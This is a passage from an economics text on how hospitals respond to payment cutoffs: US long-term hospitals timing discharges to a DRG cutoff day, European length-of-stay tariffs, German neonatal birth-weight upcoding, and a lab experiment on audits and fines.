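Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (2018), averaged the payment schedule over all diagnoses. Payment rose by about $1,380 a day up to the cutoff, jumped by $13,625 on the cutoff day, which was about ten days' worth of earlier payments, and then stayed flat. They doubt that anyone intended the jump. Payments for short stays roughly covered the cost so far, while the full price roughly covered the average cost of a whole stay, so the payment had to jump from one to the other at the cutoff. CMS raised the payments for short stays in fiscal year 2018,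 but a smaller jump remains.

Hospitals had the most money at stake in DRG 207, which covers patients with lung disease who need a ventilator for more than 96 hours. Between 2005 and 2010, its cutoff was day 29. According to Eliason and colleagues, a hospital that discharged such a patient the day before the cutoff received $47,538 on average and lost $1,406. Once the patient reached the cutoff, the payment was $78,530, and hospitals that discharged the patient a day after the cutoff made an average profit of $28,328.

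After that, each extra night added costs but no revenue for the hospital. Costs for this DRG averaged about $1,689 a day, so the profit would last about 17 days, and in the data it ran out at around day 45. These cost figures are rough because Eliason and colleagues derived them from each hospital's overall ratio of costs to charges, which probably overstates the cost of short stays and understates the cost of long ones.

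A hospital that cared only about money would therefore try to keep every patient until the cutoff and discharge them soon afterwards.

### The spike on the cutoff day

Eliason and colleagues used Medicare's records of every long-term hospital stay in fiscal year 2002 and from 2004 to 2013, with about 1.45 million stays in the later period. People in the industry call the payment cutoff the "magic day". Hospitals discharged 25.7 percent of patients in the three days just after the patients crossed it, compared with 6.8 percent in the three days just before.

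In 2002, when the old payment rule still applied, DRG 207 discharges had no visible spike on the days that later became cutoffs. Recovery times could therefore explain a later spike only if recoveries began to cluster on those days just as the prices changed. This possibility matters because CMS calculates the cutoff from how long such patients usually stay. If most people on ventilators recover in about a month, discharges will cluster at about a month under any payment rule.

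The spike also moved with the cutoff. In 2004, when the cutoff was day 30, 2.1 percent of patients left the day before it and 4.6 percent left on the day. By 2013 the cutoff had moved to day 27, and 1.4 percent left the day before it and 10.2 percent left on the day. Better treatment could make the cutoff earlier by shortening stays, since CMS recalculates it from recent stays. But better treatment would shift the whole distribution of stays, and there is no reason it would concentrate discharges on one day. Other common DRGs, with their own cutoffs, show the same pattern.

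To put a number on the effect, Eliason and colleagues modelled the chance that a patient still in hospital leaves on a given day:

chance of discharge = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁t + γ₂t² + μₛ)

Here t is the number of days since admission, s is the number of days before or after the cutoff, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The terms in t describe how discharges would change smoothly as patients recover, and μₛ measures any additional effect of being s days from the cutoff. These effects are separable only because the cutoff changed between years. Day 28, for example, was the cutoff in some years but not in others. When the cutoff was day 29, the chance of discharge was 1.11 percent on day 28 and 8.86 percent on day 29, about eight times as high.

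Deaths provide a further check. A hospital can choose when to send a patient home but not when a patient dies. If the patients' condition changed abruptly on the cutoff day, or if the records had some quirk at that point, deaths might well spike too. The online appendix by Eliason and colleagues gives the shares for DRG 207, calculated separately for each way a stay can end:

| How the stay ended | Day before cutoff | Cutoff day | Ratio |
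|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge home | 1.7% | 10.3% | 6.1 |
| Discharge to a nursing facility | 0.9% | 7.6% | 8.4 |
| Transfer to an ordinary hospital | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.5 |
| Death | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.1 |

Eliason and colleagues expected the largest effect among patients going home, because no other institution examines them on arrival. The share discharged on the cutoff day is highest for that group, but the ratio is higher for patients going to nursing facilities. The results fit well with the broader prediction that hospitals time the discharges they control most, and deaths stay flat around the cutoff.

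The response was also larger where more money was at stake. Profit jumped at the cutoff by about $30,000 for DRG 207 (a ratio of 8.0), $12,000 for respiratory failure (6.3), $11,000 for sepsis (6.6) and $9,000 for serious lung infections (3.8). Four diagnoses are not many, and the middle two are in the wrong order, but if the response were just a coincidence in recovery times, there would be no reason to expect higher ratios where profit jumped more.

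The spike grew over the decade. In DRG 207, the ratio of discharges on the cutoff day to discharges on the previous day rose from 2.2 in 2004 to 7.3 in 2013, or to 5.4 by the appendix's slightly different figures. Hospitals may have learned how to hit the cutoff, or the incentive may have been weaker in 2004, when Medicare was still phasing in the new prices. Eliason and colleagues leave the question open.

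### Why there is no hole just below the cutoff

In the bonus example from the theory section, the agents who move leave a gap just below the cutoff. Einav and colleagues, who pooled all diagnoses, found no sudden drop just before the cutoff in the share of stays ending each day, which was already low well in advance. The share jumped from about 2 percent to 9 percent on the cutoff day and stayed high for another seven to ten days.

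They explain this by noting that a hospital decides each day whether to keep a patient. The gain from keeping a patient tonight is roughly the profit at the cutoff multiplied by the chance that the patient will stay until then. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each day that the patient dies, relapses or leaves for some other unavoidable reason. The chance of reaching the cutoff is 98 percent one day before it, 82 percent (0.98¹⁰) ten days before, and 74 percent fifteen days before. Two weeks before the cutoff, the hospital therefore already has most of the incentive it will have on the last night, so the missing discharges are spread over many days.

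An analyst who measured the harm only by the shortfall in discharges next to the spike would miss most of the extra nights. Einav and colleagues estimate that under the old payment rule, 44 percent of stays would have ended before the day later set as the cutoff. In Eliason and colleagues' data for 2004 to 2013, about 32 percent did. The comparison is rough because the patients changed somewhat between the periods, but it suggests that many stays that would have ended early under the old rule reached the cutoff under the new one. Eliason and colleagues estimate by simulation that patients stayed about eight days longer on average than they would have if payment had not depended on length of stay.

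### For-profit hospitals and chains

Two companies, Kindred Healthcare and Select Medical, ran nearly 40 percent of long-term hospitals. They had grown largely by buying existing hospitals, so Eliason and colleagues could compare the same hospitals under different owners. The table gives their estimates of the daily chance of discharge for DRG 207 patients, whose cutoff was day 29.

| Type of hospital | Day before cutoff | Cutoff day | Ratio |
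|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 0.97% | 9.28% | 9.6 |
| Non-profit | 1.53% | 7.61% | 5.0 |
| Kindred or Select | 0.95% | 9.54% | 10.0 |
| Any other owner | 1.31% | 8.02% | 6.1 |
| Before purchase by Kindred or Select | 1.48% | 9.94% | 6.7 |
| After purchase | 0.66% | 11.07% | 16.8 |
| Never purchased by them | 1.13% | 8.53% | 7.5 |
| Inside an ordinary hospital | 1.20% | 11.31% | 9.4 |
| Stand-alone | 1.05% | 7.73% | 7.3 |

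Differences between for-profit and non-profit hospitals could come from different patients or different local nursing homes. Chains' purchases of hospitals give better evidence, because the building and the surrounding population stay the same. Before they were bought, these hospitals had a slightly smaller ratio than those the chains never bought, so the chains don't seem to have picked hospitals that were already unusually good at timing discharges.

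Some of the rise in the ratio after a purchase may reflect a general trend, since the spike was growing across hospitals over time. That can't explain all of it, because the ratio after purchase is about twice the average for all hospitals even in 2013. The ratio also exaggerates the change. The chance of leaving on the cutoff day rose only from about 10 to 11 percent, while the chance of leaving the day before fell by more than half. The new owners seem mainly to have kept patients from leaving just before the cutoff.

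(The article's text gives a raw ratio of 8.7 before purchase and 15.1 afterwards. In the appendix the earlier ratio is 6.2, and 8.7 is the percentage of patients who left on the cutoff day, so the text has probably picked up the wrong number.)

The ratio was also higher at busier hospitals. It was 3 in the least busy tenth, measured by Medicare patient-days per bed, and about 9 to 11 in the busier half. A hospital with patients waiting for beds gains more from discharging someone after the cutoff. The measure of busyness is crude because it leaves out patients with other insurance.

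The ratio was higher for Black patients than for white patients in the same hospitals (9.9 against 7.8). Eliason and colleagues suggest that hospitals may find it easier to time the discharge of patients who have less say over their care. The difference is only just statistically significant, but in their separate model of daily discharge decisions, payment also weighed more heavily for Black patients.

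### What managers did

Statistics can show that hospitals responded to the cutoff but not how managers passed the instruction to staff, so Eliason and colleagues draw on journalism for that. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* described meetings where staff discussed treatment plans with printouts showing when each patient's payment would rise. Administrators sometimes ordered extra services partly to keep patients until that date, and discharged patients who were losing the hospital money even if their condition had not improved. Bonuses depended partly on the share of patients discharged at or near the cutoff.

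An earlier press report, from 2010, described a Medicare inspector's findings at a Select hospital in Kansas. A case manager had refused to discharge a patient whose doctor and family wanted her to go, after the hospital calculated that it would lose $3,853.52 if she left. These accounts come from particular hospitals and don't show how common such practices were. They fit the purchase results well, since a chain can install a tracking system and a bonus scheme soon after buying a hospital.

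Kim and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already described the spike in *Health Affairs* in 2015. They compared Medicare discharges in fiscal year 2002 with those from 2005 to 2010, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Long-term care hospitals time discharges to increase payments*. Kim said in an interview, published as *Lump Sum Payments To Long-term Care Hospitals May Have Created Incentive*, that very few patients left before the cutoff, whereas in 2002 discharges had been evenly spread around the same days. Medical Xpress (2015) reported the group's conclusion that money, and not only patients' needs, appeared to determine when people left. Three research groups have found the same spike. They all used Medicare's records, so their agreement makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely but adds little new data.

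### Which patients waited, and whether it harmed them

To find out which patients the hospitals were holding back, Einav and colleagues divided patients discharged alive into two groups. One group went home or to less intensive care, such as a nursing home. The other went to an ordinary hospital or a hospice, usually because they were getting worse. Nearly all of the spike in discharges came from the first, healthier group. Patients who left on the cutoff day were also much less likely to die in the following month than those who left just before it.

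Among patients going to less intensive care, however, those who left at the cutoff were sicker than those who had left earlier. Medicare spent about $20,000 per patient on their later care, compared with about $10,000 for the earlier group. Before the cutoff, hospitals appear to have let only their healthiest patients go home or to a nursing facility, and to have started discharging less healthy ones once they had earned the full payment.

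If the extra nights were dangerous, or if hospitals discharged patients too soon after the cutoff, the harm might be visible in death rates. About 30 percent of these very sick patients die within 90 days of admission. Einav and colleagues looked for an effect on deaths in two ways.

The simpler way was to follow every patient from admission, including after discharge, and check whether the daily death rate changed at the cutoff. If the researchers had counted only deaths inside the hospital, the rate could have changed at the cutoff merely because healthier patients had just left. They found no change and could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points in a daily rate of 0.6 percent, a relative increase of about 8 percent.

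The researchers also studied the small yearly changes in each DRG's cutoff. When a cutoff moved one day later, the average stay lengthened by 0.3 days, with no detectable change in deaths. For each extra day in hospital, they could rule out a relative increase of more than 1.8 percent or a relative decrease of more than 4.3 percent in deaths within 90 days.

That is a tight limit for one day. But if hospitals were holding patients for about a week and the effects added up, the same limit would allow an increase of around 13 percent, which would be serious. The result is therefore better evidence against a large danger from each extra night than against a moderate danger from the whole practice of holding patients. Einav and colleagues also note that a null average could hide harm to some kinds of patient or at some hospitals.

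Death rates also don't cover infections, bedsores, confusion or the misery of spending another week in hospital for no medical reason. Einav and colleagues did not test these outcomes because the records aren't comparable between places. Hospitals record the infections patients catch there, for instance, but nobody systematically records infections at home.

Independent evidence gives some support to the finding on deaths. *Comparative effectiveness of long-term acute care hospital versus skilled nursing facility transfer* followed Medicare patients in a region that uses long-term hospitals heavily. Patients sent to long-term hospitals and those sent to nursing facilities had similar death rates, recovery at 60 days and days at home. The long-term hospital patients cost about $16,000 more over a year. If the two settings are nearly interchangeable for many patients, an extra week in the more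 expensive one would waste money without causing many deaths.

### What the hospitals can say in reply

The industry can reasonably point out that when a hospital discharged a patient on the cutoff day, it recorded the stay truthfully and received the price Medicare set. Medicare's own rule penalised hospitals for letting patients go home on day 28.

Discharge dates also involve judgement. A patient may be fit to leave on any of several days, and choosing the one that brings the highest payment might harm nobody. This could explain the spike, but it is a weaker defence of the longer stays. If the simulation is right, the average delay was about eight days, which is too long to be just a choice between equally suitable dates.

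The hospitals' best argument is that prospective payment is supposed to let gains on some patients cover losses on others, and the losses can be large. For DRG 207 patients who went home or to a nursing facility, the average payment of $71,108 was below the estimated cost of $74,390. A hospital that gave up its profitable discharges at day 29 would still have to treat the patients who stay for 60 days. But company reports cited by Einav and colleagues show that the two big chains made substantial profits in the divisions that included long-term hospitals. Before interest, taxes and amortization, these profits were 22 to 29 percent of revenue at Kindred and 16 to 22 percent at Select.

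### Weaker responses in Europe

Other countries have also tied payment to length of stay, with more mixed results. In the Netherlands, inpatient rehabilitation moves to a higher tariff once a patient has stayed 15 days, which adds about €9,000 for someone recovering from a brain disorder. *Length of hospital stays and financial incentives* (Gaspar, Croes and colleagues, 2023) examined about 33,800 claims, mostly from specialised rehabilitation centres. It found that 88.7 percent of stays lasted at least 15 days. After allowing for patients' characteristics and the day of the week, the chance of discharge rose much more between day 14 and day 15 than between the end of any other week and the start of the next.

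Unlike the US hospitals, the Dutch centres kept many patients well beyond the cutoff. Gaspar and colleagues interpret this as altruism, because a centre could have earned more by replacing each patient on day 15. That is possible, and almost all the staff were on fixed salaries. But people with brain injuries or paraplegia often need long treatment anyway, and replacing a patient is profitable only if another is waiting. The study also has no data from a period without the cutoff. Its evidence for a response at day 15 is good, but the 88.7 percent doesn't measure the size of that response, since many of these patients would have stayed more than two weeks under any tariff.

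Gaspar and colleagues also raise the possibility that Dutch centres may have avoided short inpatient stays by treating patients as outpatients, even when they needed care around the clock. In that case, not all of the missing short stays would have become long ones. The US studies mostly set this possibility aside.

In 2009, the Swiss canton of Zurich changed the tariff at one large psychiatric hospital and left other hospitals on daily rates. The new tariff paid a high daily rate for five days, a one-off payment on day 6 and a low daily rate after that. *Marginal revenue and length of stay in inpatient psychiatry* (Pletscher, 2015) compares this hospital with the others. For patients from outside the canton, whose whole payment followed the new tariff, the daily rate after day 5 fell from 803 to 546 francs. Their discharge rate from day 6 onwards rose by nearly 90 percent relative to the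 change in the first five days. Pletscher found no response for Zurich residents, for whom only the insurers' half of the payment followed the tariff.

Pletscher concludes that a hospital reacts only if the daily rate falls by enough. The evidence is thin, because outsiders made up only about 5 percent of the hospital's patients, or roughly 110 stays before the change. The one-off payment also makes the result harder to interpret. Outsiders brought in 7,720 francs on day 6, which gave the hospital a reason to keep them until then, while the lower rate gave it a reason to discharge them afterwards. Discharges of outsiders in the first five days did fall, but not by enough to rule out chance.

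German psychiatric hospitals showed no detectable response to a payment cutoff. Under a new payment system, the daily rate dropped by 16 to 32 percent at a cutoff between day 10 and day 22, depending on the diagnosis. The authorities removed these drops in 2015. Pott, Stargardt and colleagues (2020), in *Do discontinuities in marginal reimbursement affect inpatient psychiatric care in Germany?*, compared 12,627 cases at 82 hospitals before and after the change. In the three days before the cutoff, 4.9 percent of patients left when the drop was in place and 4.6 percent left when it was not. In their comparison within hospitals, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of leaving in those three days runs from about 11 percent lower to 25 percent higher. That range allows for a modest response, but nothing close to the eightfold jump in the United States.

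### What separates strong responses from weak ones

The shape of the payment schedules explains much of the contrast. The US and Dutch schedules have a notch, while the German one had only a kink, a much weaker incentive. A German hospital that kept a patient past the cutoff still earned 68 to 84 percent of the earlier rate for each further day. For one typical diagnosis, the payment per day, averaged over the whole stay, fell by only 1.6 percent at the cutoff. German psychiatric beds were 93 percent full and patients waited about a month, so a hospital could still have gained a little by replacing patients early.

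How much of the money the hospital keeps also matters. In those years, German psychiatric hospitals received partial compensation if their revenue fell short of an agreed budget and had to repay part of any excess. A hospital could therefore gain less from an early discharge that raised revenue than the price list suggested.

Ownership and pay also affect how providers respond to payment cutoffs. An earlier study of Dutch outpatient rehabilitation, which Gaspar and colleagues summarise, found that ordinary hospitals did not respond to a cutoff, rehabilitation centres responded moderately, and profit-oriented independent centres responded strongly. Self-employed Dutch mental health providers, who could nearly double their revenue by treating a patient past a time limit, also extended treatment. But ownership can't account for most of the American spike in discharges, since even non-profit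 long-term hospitals were five times as likely to discharge a patient on the cutoff day as on the day before.

Pott and colleagues suggest the direction of the incentive matters too. The American and Dutch cutoffs reward keeping a patient longer, while the German one rewarded discharging a patient sooner. A doctor may think a few unnecessary days do little harm but still refuse to discharge someone who is severely depressed. The type of illness may also matter. Norton, Harold and Lindrooth (2002) studied 8,509 people with severe mental illness whose hospitals moved from daily rates to a price per case. Length of stay responded to the average payment for the stay, but not to the loss of payment for an extra day. In Zurich, the estimated response was larger for moderately ill patients than for severely ill ones, though both estimates were imprecise.

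Finally, hospitals may need time to adapt to payment rules. In 2014 the German patients were in hospitals that had used the new payment system for an average of only 152 days, and the authorities removed the payment drops the following year. American long-term hospitals had most of a decade to adapt, and their spike in discharges for DRG 207 was much smaller in 2004 than in 2013.

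## Birth weights near payment cutoffs: national records and laboratory experiments

Unlike length of stay, birth weight is easy to falsify but hard to change, so any bunching at a birth-weight cutoff should come almost entirely from falsified records. Researchers have studied this falsification using Germany's national birth records and laboratory experiments that copy part of the German price list.

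### What a few grams are worth

Before 2003, German hospitals received a daily rate for newborn care. The DRG system, voluntary in its first year, made the price depend on birth weight, along with surgery, complications, hours on a ventilator and early death. Lighter babies need more care, so the price rises as weight falls, and it jumps at eight cutoffs. Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, give average figures for 2010, leaving out surgery:

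| Recorded birth weight | Payment if the baby survives (euros) | Average stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 600 g | 80,083 | 91.9 |
| 600–749 g | 79,620 | 87.3 |
| 750–874 g | 63,540 | 73.9 |
| 875–999 g | 45,985 | 63.4 |
| 1,000–1,249 g | 34,075 | 45.2 |
| 1,250–1,499 g | 27,205 | 36.6 |
| 1,500–1,999 g | 13,848 | 12.3 |
| 2,000–2,499 g | 4,080 | 5.1 |
| 2,500 g and over | 1,108 | 3.5 |

Hospitals were paid 13,357 euros more for a baby just under 1,500 grams than for one just over, though the cost of care hardly differs. Each price is meant to cover the average cost of its weight class, so a hospital will usually lose money on a baby of 1,510 grams, who is among the lightest and most expensive to treat in the class. If the midwife records 1,490 grams instead, the hospital will usually make a profit on the same baby.

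The price list has an exception for babies who die within about four days. The hospital receives 3,037 euros for these babies, regardless of their birth weight.

A false birth weight is very hard to prove. Newborns lose about 10 percent of their weight in the first few days, so a later weighing can't show whether a recorded birth weight of 1,490 grams was accurate. The doctors and midwives who weigh the baby also record the weight on the chart, so a coding audit, which compares the bill with the chart, would not reveal a false weight.

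### How many babies hospitals shifted

Jürges and Köberlein used official records of about 10 million German births from 1996 to 2010, with weights to the gram. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519.

Their simplest measure is R, the share of births near a cutoff that are recorded below it. If true weights were spread evenly and recorded accurately, R would be one half. If staff instead record some of the babies just above the cutoff as just below it, the fraction they shift is 2R − 1. In the 2008 example, R is 742/807, or 0.92, which implies that staff shifted about 84 percent of the babies who weighed just above 1,500 grams. This estimate is rough. Births become more common as weight rises through this range, which makes it too low, but staff may also have shifted babies from more than 20 grams above the cutoff, which would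 make it too high.

To count cases, Jürges and Köberlein compared the actual numbers in the 30 grams below each cutoff with a smooth curve, as in the tax studies. The totals for 2003 to 2010 are theirs, and dividing one by the other gives the last column:

| Cutoff | Babies shifted | Extra payment (million euros) | Gain per baby (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 g | 250 | 0.9 | 3,500 |
| 750 g | 665 | 6.8 | 10,200 |
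| 875 g | 114 | 1.5 | 13,200 |
| 1,000 g | 1,941 | 20.8 | 10,700 |
| 1,250 g | 1,160 | 9.0 | 7,800 |
| 1,500 g | 3,908 | 45.7 | 11,700 |
| 2,000 g | 3,051 | 26.1 | 8,500 |
| 2,500 g | 1,044 | 3.2 | 3,100 |
| All | 12,133 | 114.0 | 9,400 |

Nearly all of these babies were recorded as weighing within 20 grams of the cutoff. Their yearly number rose from 562 in 2003 to 2,012 in 2010, though about a third of hospitals had not yet joined the system in 2003.

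### Rounding, and bunching before the reform

Midwives often round weights to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, and most of the cutoffs fall on these round numbers. A midwife who rounds 1,496 grams up to 1,500 costs the hospital more than 13,000 euros, so rounding reduces the bunching below cutoffs that the payment rules encourage. Rounding became less common over the period, partly because hospitals bought digital scales, and the share of weights at exact multiples of 100 grams fell from 17.2 to 12.8 percent. This complicates the analysis, because more precise weighing would raise the share of babies below each cutoff without any dishonesty.

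Jürges and Köberlein estimated how much rounding inflates the counts at round numbers and removed that excess from the distribution, assuming that staff round equally often at weights that affect payment and weights that don't. They also looked at 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where the payment does not change. The share of babies recorded just below these weights stayed at about 40 percent, with no change in 2003. When they excluded babies recorded at exactly the payment cutoffs or these comparison weights, the share below still rose at the payment cutoffs and stayed near one half at the comparison weights. They found no effect of the reform among stillbirths, for which hospitals get no newborn payment, though the numbers were small.

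Less rounding could explain part of the change, but not all of it. Once payment depended on the 1,500-gram cutoff, an honest midwife might have read the scale more carefully near that weight than near 1,700 grams. Careful reading would leave roughly equal numbers of births on either side of the cutoff, but there were 742 on one side and 65 on the other.

Some bunching predated the payment reform. In the 1990s, more babies than expected were already recorded just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams, the limits for "extremely low" and "very low" birth weight. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that quality surveys gave hospitals a reason to shift babies into these categories, since a hospital could then report more very small babies and a better survival rate among them. Hospitals may have had a similar motive at 1,250 grams, because from 2006 top-level centres had to treat a minimum number of babies below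 that weight. The estimated number of babies shifted at that cutoff rose from 94 in 2005 to 159 in 2006.

The growth in bunching after 2003 is good evidence that payment mattered, but the total of 12,133 does not isolate its effect. The smooth curve removes all bunching in a given year, whatever its cause, so the total includes babies whom staff would have shifted across a cutoff under the old daily rates too. The two cutoffs with older bunching account for almost half of the total. Jürges and Köberlein describe their figure as a minimum, which seems too confident if they mean the effect of DRG payment alone.

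The cutoff at 2,000 grams is the most useful one for isolating the effect of money. *Is it good to be too light?* (Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann, 2017) reports that it marks no diagnostic category and appears in none of the German guidelines on newborn care. Bunching emerged there only after the reform, and hospitals shifted about 3,000 babies.

### Where staff shifted most

Jürges and Köberlein also tested whether staff shifted more babies where the price jump was larger. Across the five cutoffs from 1,000 grams upward, the share of babies shifted rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for each additional 1,000 euros. When they included all eight cutoffs and weighted them equally, the increase was only 1 percentage point and could easily have been due to chance.

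These comparisons don't separate the effect of the payment jump's size from the effects of other differences between cutoffs. A better method is to follow each cutoff as its payment jump changed from year to year. This method shows an increase of 1.2 to 1.8 points per 1,000 euros for the upper five cutoffs, on the edge of statistical significance, and roughly zero for all eight. The evidence that staff responded to the exact size of the jump is therefore fairly weak.

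The 875-gram cutoff had the largest payment gain per baby but the fewest shifted babies. About as many babies were born weighing around 750 grams, and staff shifted nearly six times as many there for a smaller gain, so the rarity of such small babies doesn't explain the difference. Jürges and Köberlein suspect that 875 is hard to remember. This fits the tax studies, in which people responded only to cutoffs they knew about, and it suggests that many of those falsifying weights relied on memory instead of checking a price list.

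Shifting was also more common where the hospital stood to gain. An ordinary maternity clinic sends a very small baby to a specialised centre, which receives the money for the care. Births with a newborn specialist present had a shifting rate about 25 percentage points higher than other births. Part of that gap may have causes other than financial gain. The measure counts rounding up to a cutoff as negative shifting, and clinics that seldom see tiny babies may round more. Their midwives may also not know the prices. Ownership mattered less than it did among American long-term hospitals. In an earlier version of the study, private centres, both for-profit and non-profit, shifted more than public ones, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the method.

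### Which babies staff chose

Two babies of the same weight may have been born at different stages of pregnancy, and the less mature one will usually need a longer hospital stay. Californian research cited by Jürges and Köberlein found a difference of about nine days in hospital for each week of pregnancy lost between weeks 24 and 34. Jürges and Köberlein used hospital quality records for 2006 to 2011 to estimate the normal length of pregnancy for each weight, then checked whether babies near the cutoffs differed from it. At every cutoff except 600 grams, babies just above it were more mature than expected. At 750 grams and at the three highest cutoffs, the gap in length of pregnancy between the two sides was about two to four days. Staff therefore seem to have preferred to shift the babies who would cost more to below the cutoffs.

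Hospitals were less likely to shift a baby's recorded weight below a cutoff if the baby was going to die. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition minutes after birth on a scale from 0 to 10, and a score below 4 is critical. Of the babies with a critical score at five minutes, 56 percent died within a week, compared with 0.3 percent of the others. At most cutoffs up to 1,500 grams, critical scores were more common just above the cutoff than just below it. Babies just below the cutoff were also more likely to survive their first week.

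Profit could explain why staff did not record lower weights for the dying babies, but only if a false entry also has some drawback for whoever makes it, such as guilt, effort or a slight fear of discovery. An early death cancels the gain from a lower weight. For babies up to 1,750 grams, a critical score reduces the expected gain by 68 percent, from 13,357 euros to about 4,300. A hospital that cared only about money and could not be caught would still record a lower weight for every baby, because even the reduced gain is positive.

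A hospital gains no more from shifting a baby who is expensive to treat into a better-paid class than from shifting a cheaper one, because it pays for the treatment of any baby it admits, whatever weight it records. Profit therefore does not explain the preference for shifting less mature babies. Jürges and Köberlein conclude that staff find it easier to lie when the lie brings the payment closer to the cost. This would be a sense of fair payment, and it has some basis in the tariff, which underpays hospitals on average for babies just above a cutoff. But shifting these babies overcorrects, since they become some of the cheapest to treat in the better-paid class.

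The fairness explanation is plausible, but differences between hospitals could also explain the pattern. Women who are likely to give birth very early go to specialised centres, which shift more babies below the cutoffs. Less mature babies would then be more common below the cutoffs even if midwives never chose which babies to shift. Jürges and Köberlein tested this kind of explanation for the difference in survival by restricting the analysis to births with a specialist present. The difference shrank but did not disappear. They report no such test for length of pregnancy.

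There is little sign that staff held back. They usually took only a few grams off a baby's recorded weight, but small falsifications are also the safest for them. At 1,500 grams, so few babies remained just above the cutoff that the health comparison mostly describes a small group whose recorded weights staff had no reason, or no opportunity, to change.

### Whether a lower recorded weight changed the baby's care

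Recording a baby's weight as lower than it is might help the baby. Studies from the United States and Chile, summarised by Reif and colleagues, found that babies just below 1,500 grams survived more often than those just above, apparently because the label "very low birth weight" led to more treatment. In Germany the hospital also receives more money, which it could spend on the baby.

Reif and colleagues examined claims for 985,885 hospital births from 2005 to 2011. They compared babies within 100 grams of each cutoff, allowing for the gradual effect of weight, and then added further controls one step at a time. These are the differences between babies just below and just above two of the cutoffs:

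| Comparison | Extra days in hospital at 1,000 g | Difference in deaths at 1,500 g (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for weight only | +11.2 | −5.9 |
| Also allowing for health at birth | +7.6 | −5.6 |
| Only babies who survived the first day | +5.5 | 0.0 |
| Also comparing within the same hospital | −0.5 | −0.1 |

In the first row, babies just below the payment cutoff appear to get far more care and die much less often. Both differences are gone by the last row. The difference in deaths disappears as soon as babies who died on the first day are excluded, as would happen if staff did not bother to record clearly dying babies as below the cutoff. Reif and colleagues conclude that hospitals falsified birth weights but treated babies according to their actual condition.

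Small differences remained at the two highest cutoffs. Babies just below 2,000 grams stayed in hospital 1.5 days longer than those just above, and babies just below 2,500 grams stayed 0.8 days longer. Reif and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to differences in maturity that their data record only in broad categories. Their explanation is reasonable because much larger price jumps at lower weights had no clear effect.

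The study makes a large effect on care unlikely, but its result on deaths is less certain than it appears in the table. At 1,500 grams, the margin of error around the final estimate runs from about 1.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.3 points more. Only 2.5 percent of babies in the class below that cutoff died in hospital, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Removing first-day deaths would also hide any lives that better care saved on that day.

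Other cutoffs in the same tariff could affect the baby directly. Jürges and Köberlein note that for a baby of 1,500 to 1,999 grams with significant complications, going from 120 to 121 hours on a ventilator can add about 20,000 euros to the payment, and that longer ventilation raises the risk of serious infection. Their data did not allow them to test whether hospitals prolonged ventilation to reach the cutoff. They raise a similar concern about paying by length of pregnancy, which is harder to falsify than weight. If one more day in the womb meant a much lower payment, doctors would have a reason not to delay an early labour. A measure that is harder to falsify could therefore lead doctors to make harmful decisions instead of harmlessly misreporting a weight.

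Japanese hospitals receive a daily rate for newborn intensive care, up to a maximum number of days that depends on the baby's weight class. Shigeoka and Fushimi (2014), in *Supplier-induced demand for newborn treatment*, found evidence that hospitals manipulated recorded weights at the 1,000-gram and 1,500-gram cutoffs. Jürges and Köberlein point out that this incentive is indirect, because a lower weight brings in more money only if the hospital provides the extra days. A false record could therefore lead to a change in care, which the German payment does not require.

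### Copying the tariff in a laboratory

National records can't show which individual birth weights were falsified, because nobody knows what each baby really weighed, whereas experimenters in a laboratory know the true weights. Hennig-Schmidt, Jürges and Wiesen (2019), in *Dishonesty in health care practice*, asked people to act as maternity staff under a simplified version of the German tariff. Groß, Jürges and Wiesen (2021), in *The effects of audits and fines on upcoding in neonatology*, added new sessions and separated the effect of audits from that of fines. Groß's dissertation, *Four Contributions to Experimental Health Economics* (2021), includes the second article as a chapter and describes the design in full.

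The combined sample had 197 students, 98 tested in Bonn in 2014 and 2015 and 99 in Cologne in 2019. About 61 percent studied medicine. Each saw the true weights of six babies (1,200, 1,250, 1,300, 1,350, 1,400 and 1,500 grams) in random order and entered a weight for each, in steps of 50 grams. The price changed at 1,250 and 1,500 grams. A student's earnings were

earnings = fixed sum + total payments for the reported weights − total costs for the true weights

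An honest report paid 120 cents for the 1,500-gram baby and 200 cents for each baby from 1,250 to 1,400 grams. Reporting a weight below 1,250 grams paid considerably more. The instructions said that every baby would receive the best care for its true weight, so nobody could justify lying as a way to help the baby.

The audit compared the reported birth weight with the baby's weight the next day, assuming that newborns lose 5 percent in 24 hours. A baby born at 1,500 grams would then weigh 1,425. A reported birth weight of 1,450 grams would be consistent with that, but a report of 1,200 would imply that the baby had gained weight. The audit could therefore detect any reduction of 100 grams or more, but not one of 50 grams.

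Students' options depended on the baby's weight. For the 1,250-gram baby, a safe lie of 50 grams was enough to cross a cutoff. For babies of 1,300 to 1,400 grams, only a detectable lie would cross one. For the 1,500-gram baby, students could cross one cutoff with a safe lie, or cross both with a detectable lie, which paid more.

Each student faced one of four conditions: no audit (56 students), a 10 percent chance of an audit with no fine (38), a 10 percent chance with a fine (65), or a 75 percent chance with a fine (38). Without a fine, students caught lying were only told that they had been caught. With a fine, a student caught lying about even one baby lost the payments for all six and kept only the fixed sum.

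### What audits and fines did

The percentages below allow for differences in students' age, sex, subject and personality:

| Condition | Honest, 1,300–1,400 g | Honest, 1,250 g | Honest, 1,500 g | Safe lie, 1,500 g | Detectable lie, 1,500 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 12.4% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 19.5% | 76.2% |
| 10% audit, no fine | 19.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 38.7% | 57.8% |
| 10% audit and fine | 52.4% | 5.7% | 16.3% | 58.8% | 24.9% |
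| 75% audit and fine | 73.8% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 74.8% | 7.8% |

Honesty rose from 12 to 74 percent when the only profitable lie was detectable. Rare audits had little effect without a fine, and adding the fine produced most of the improvement.

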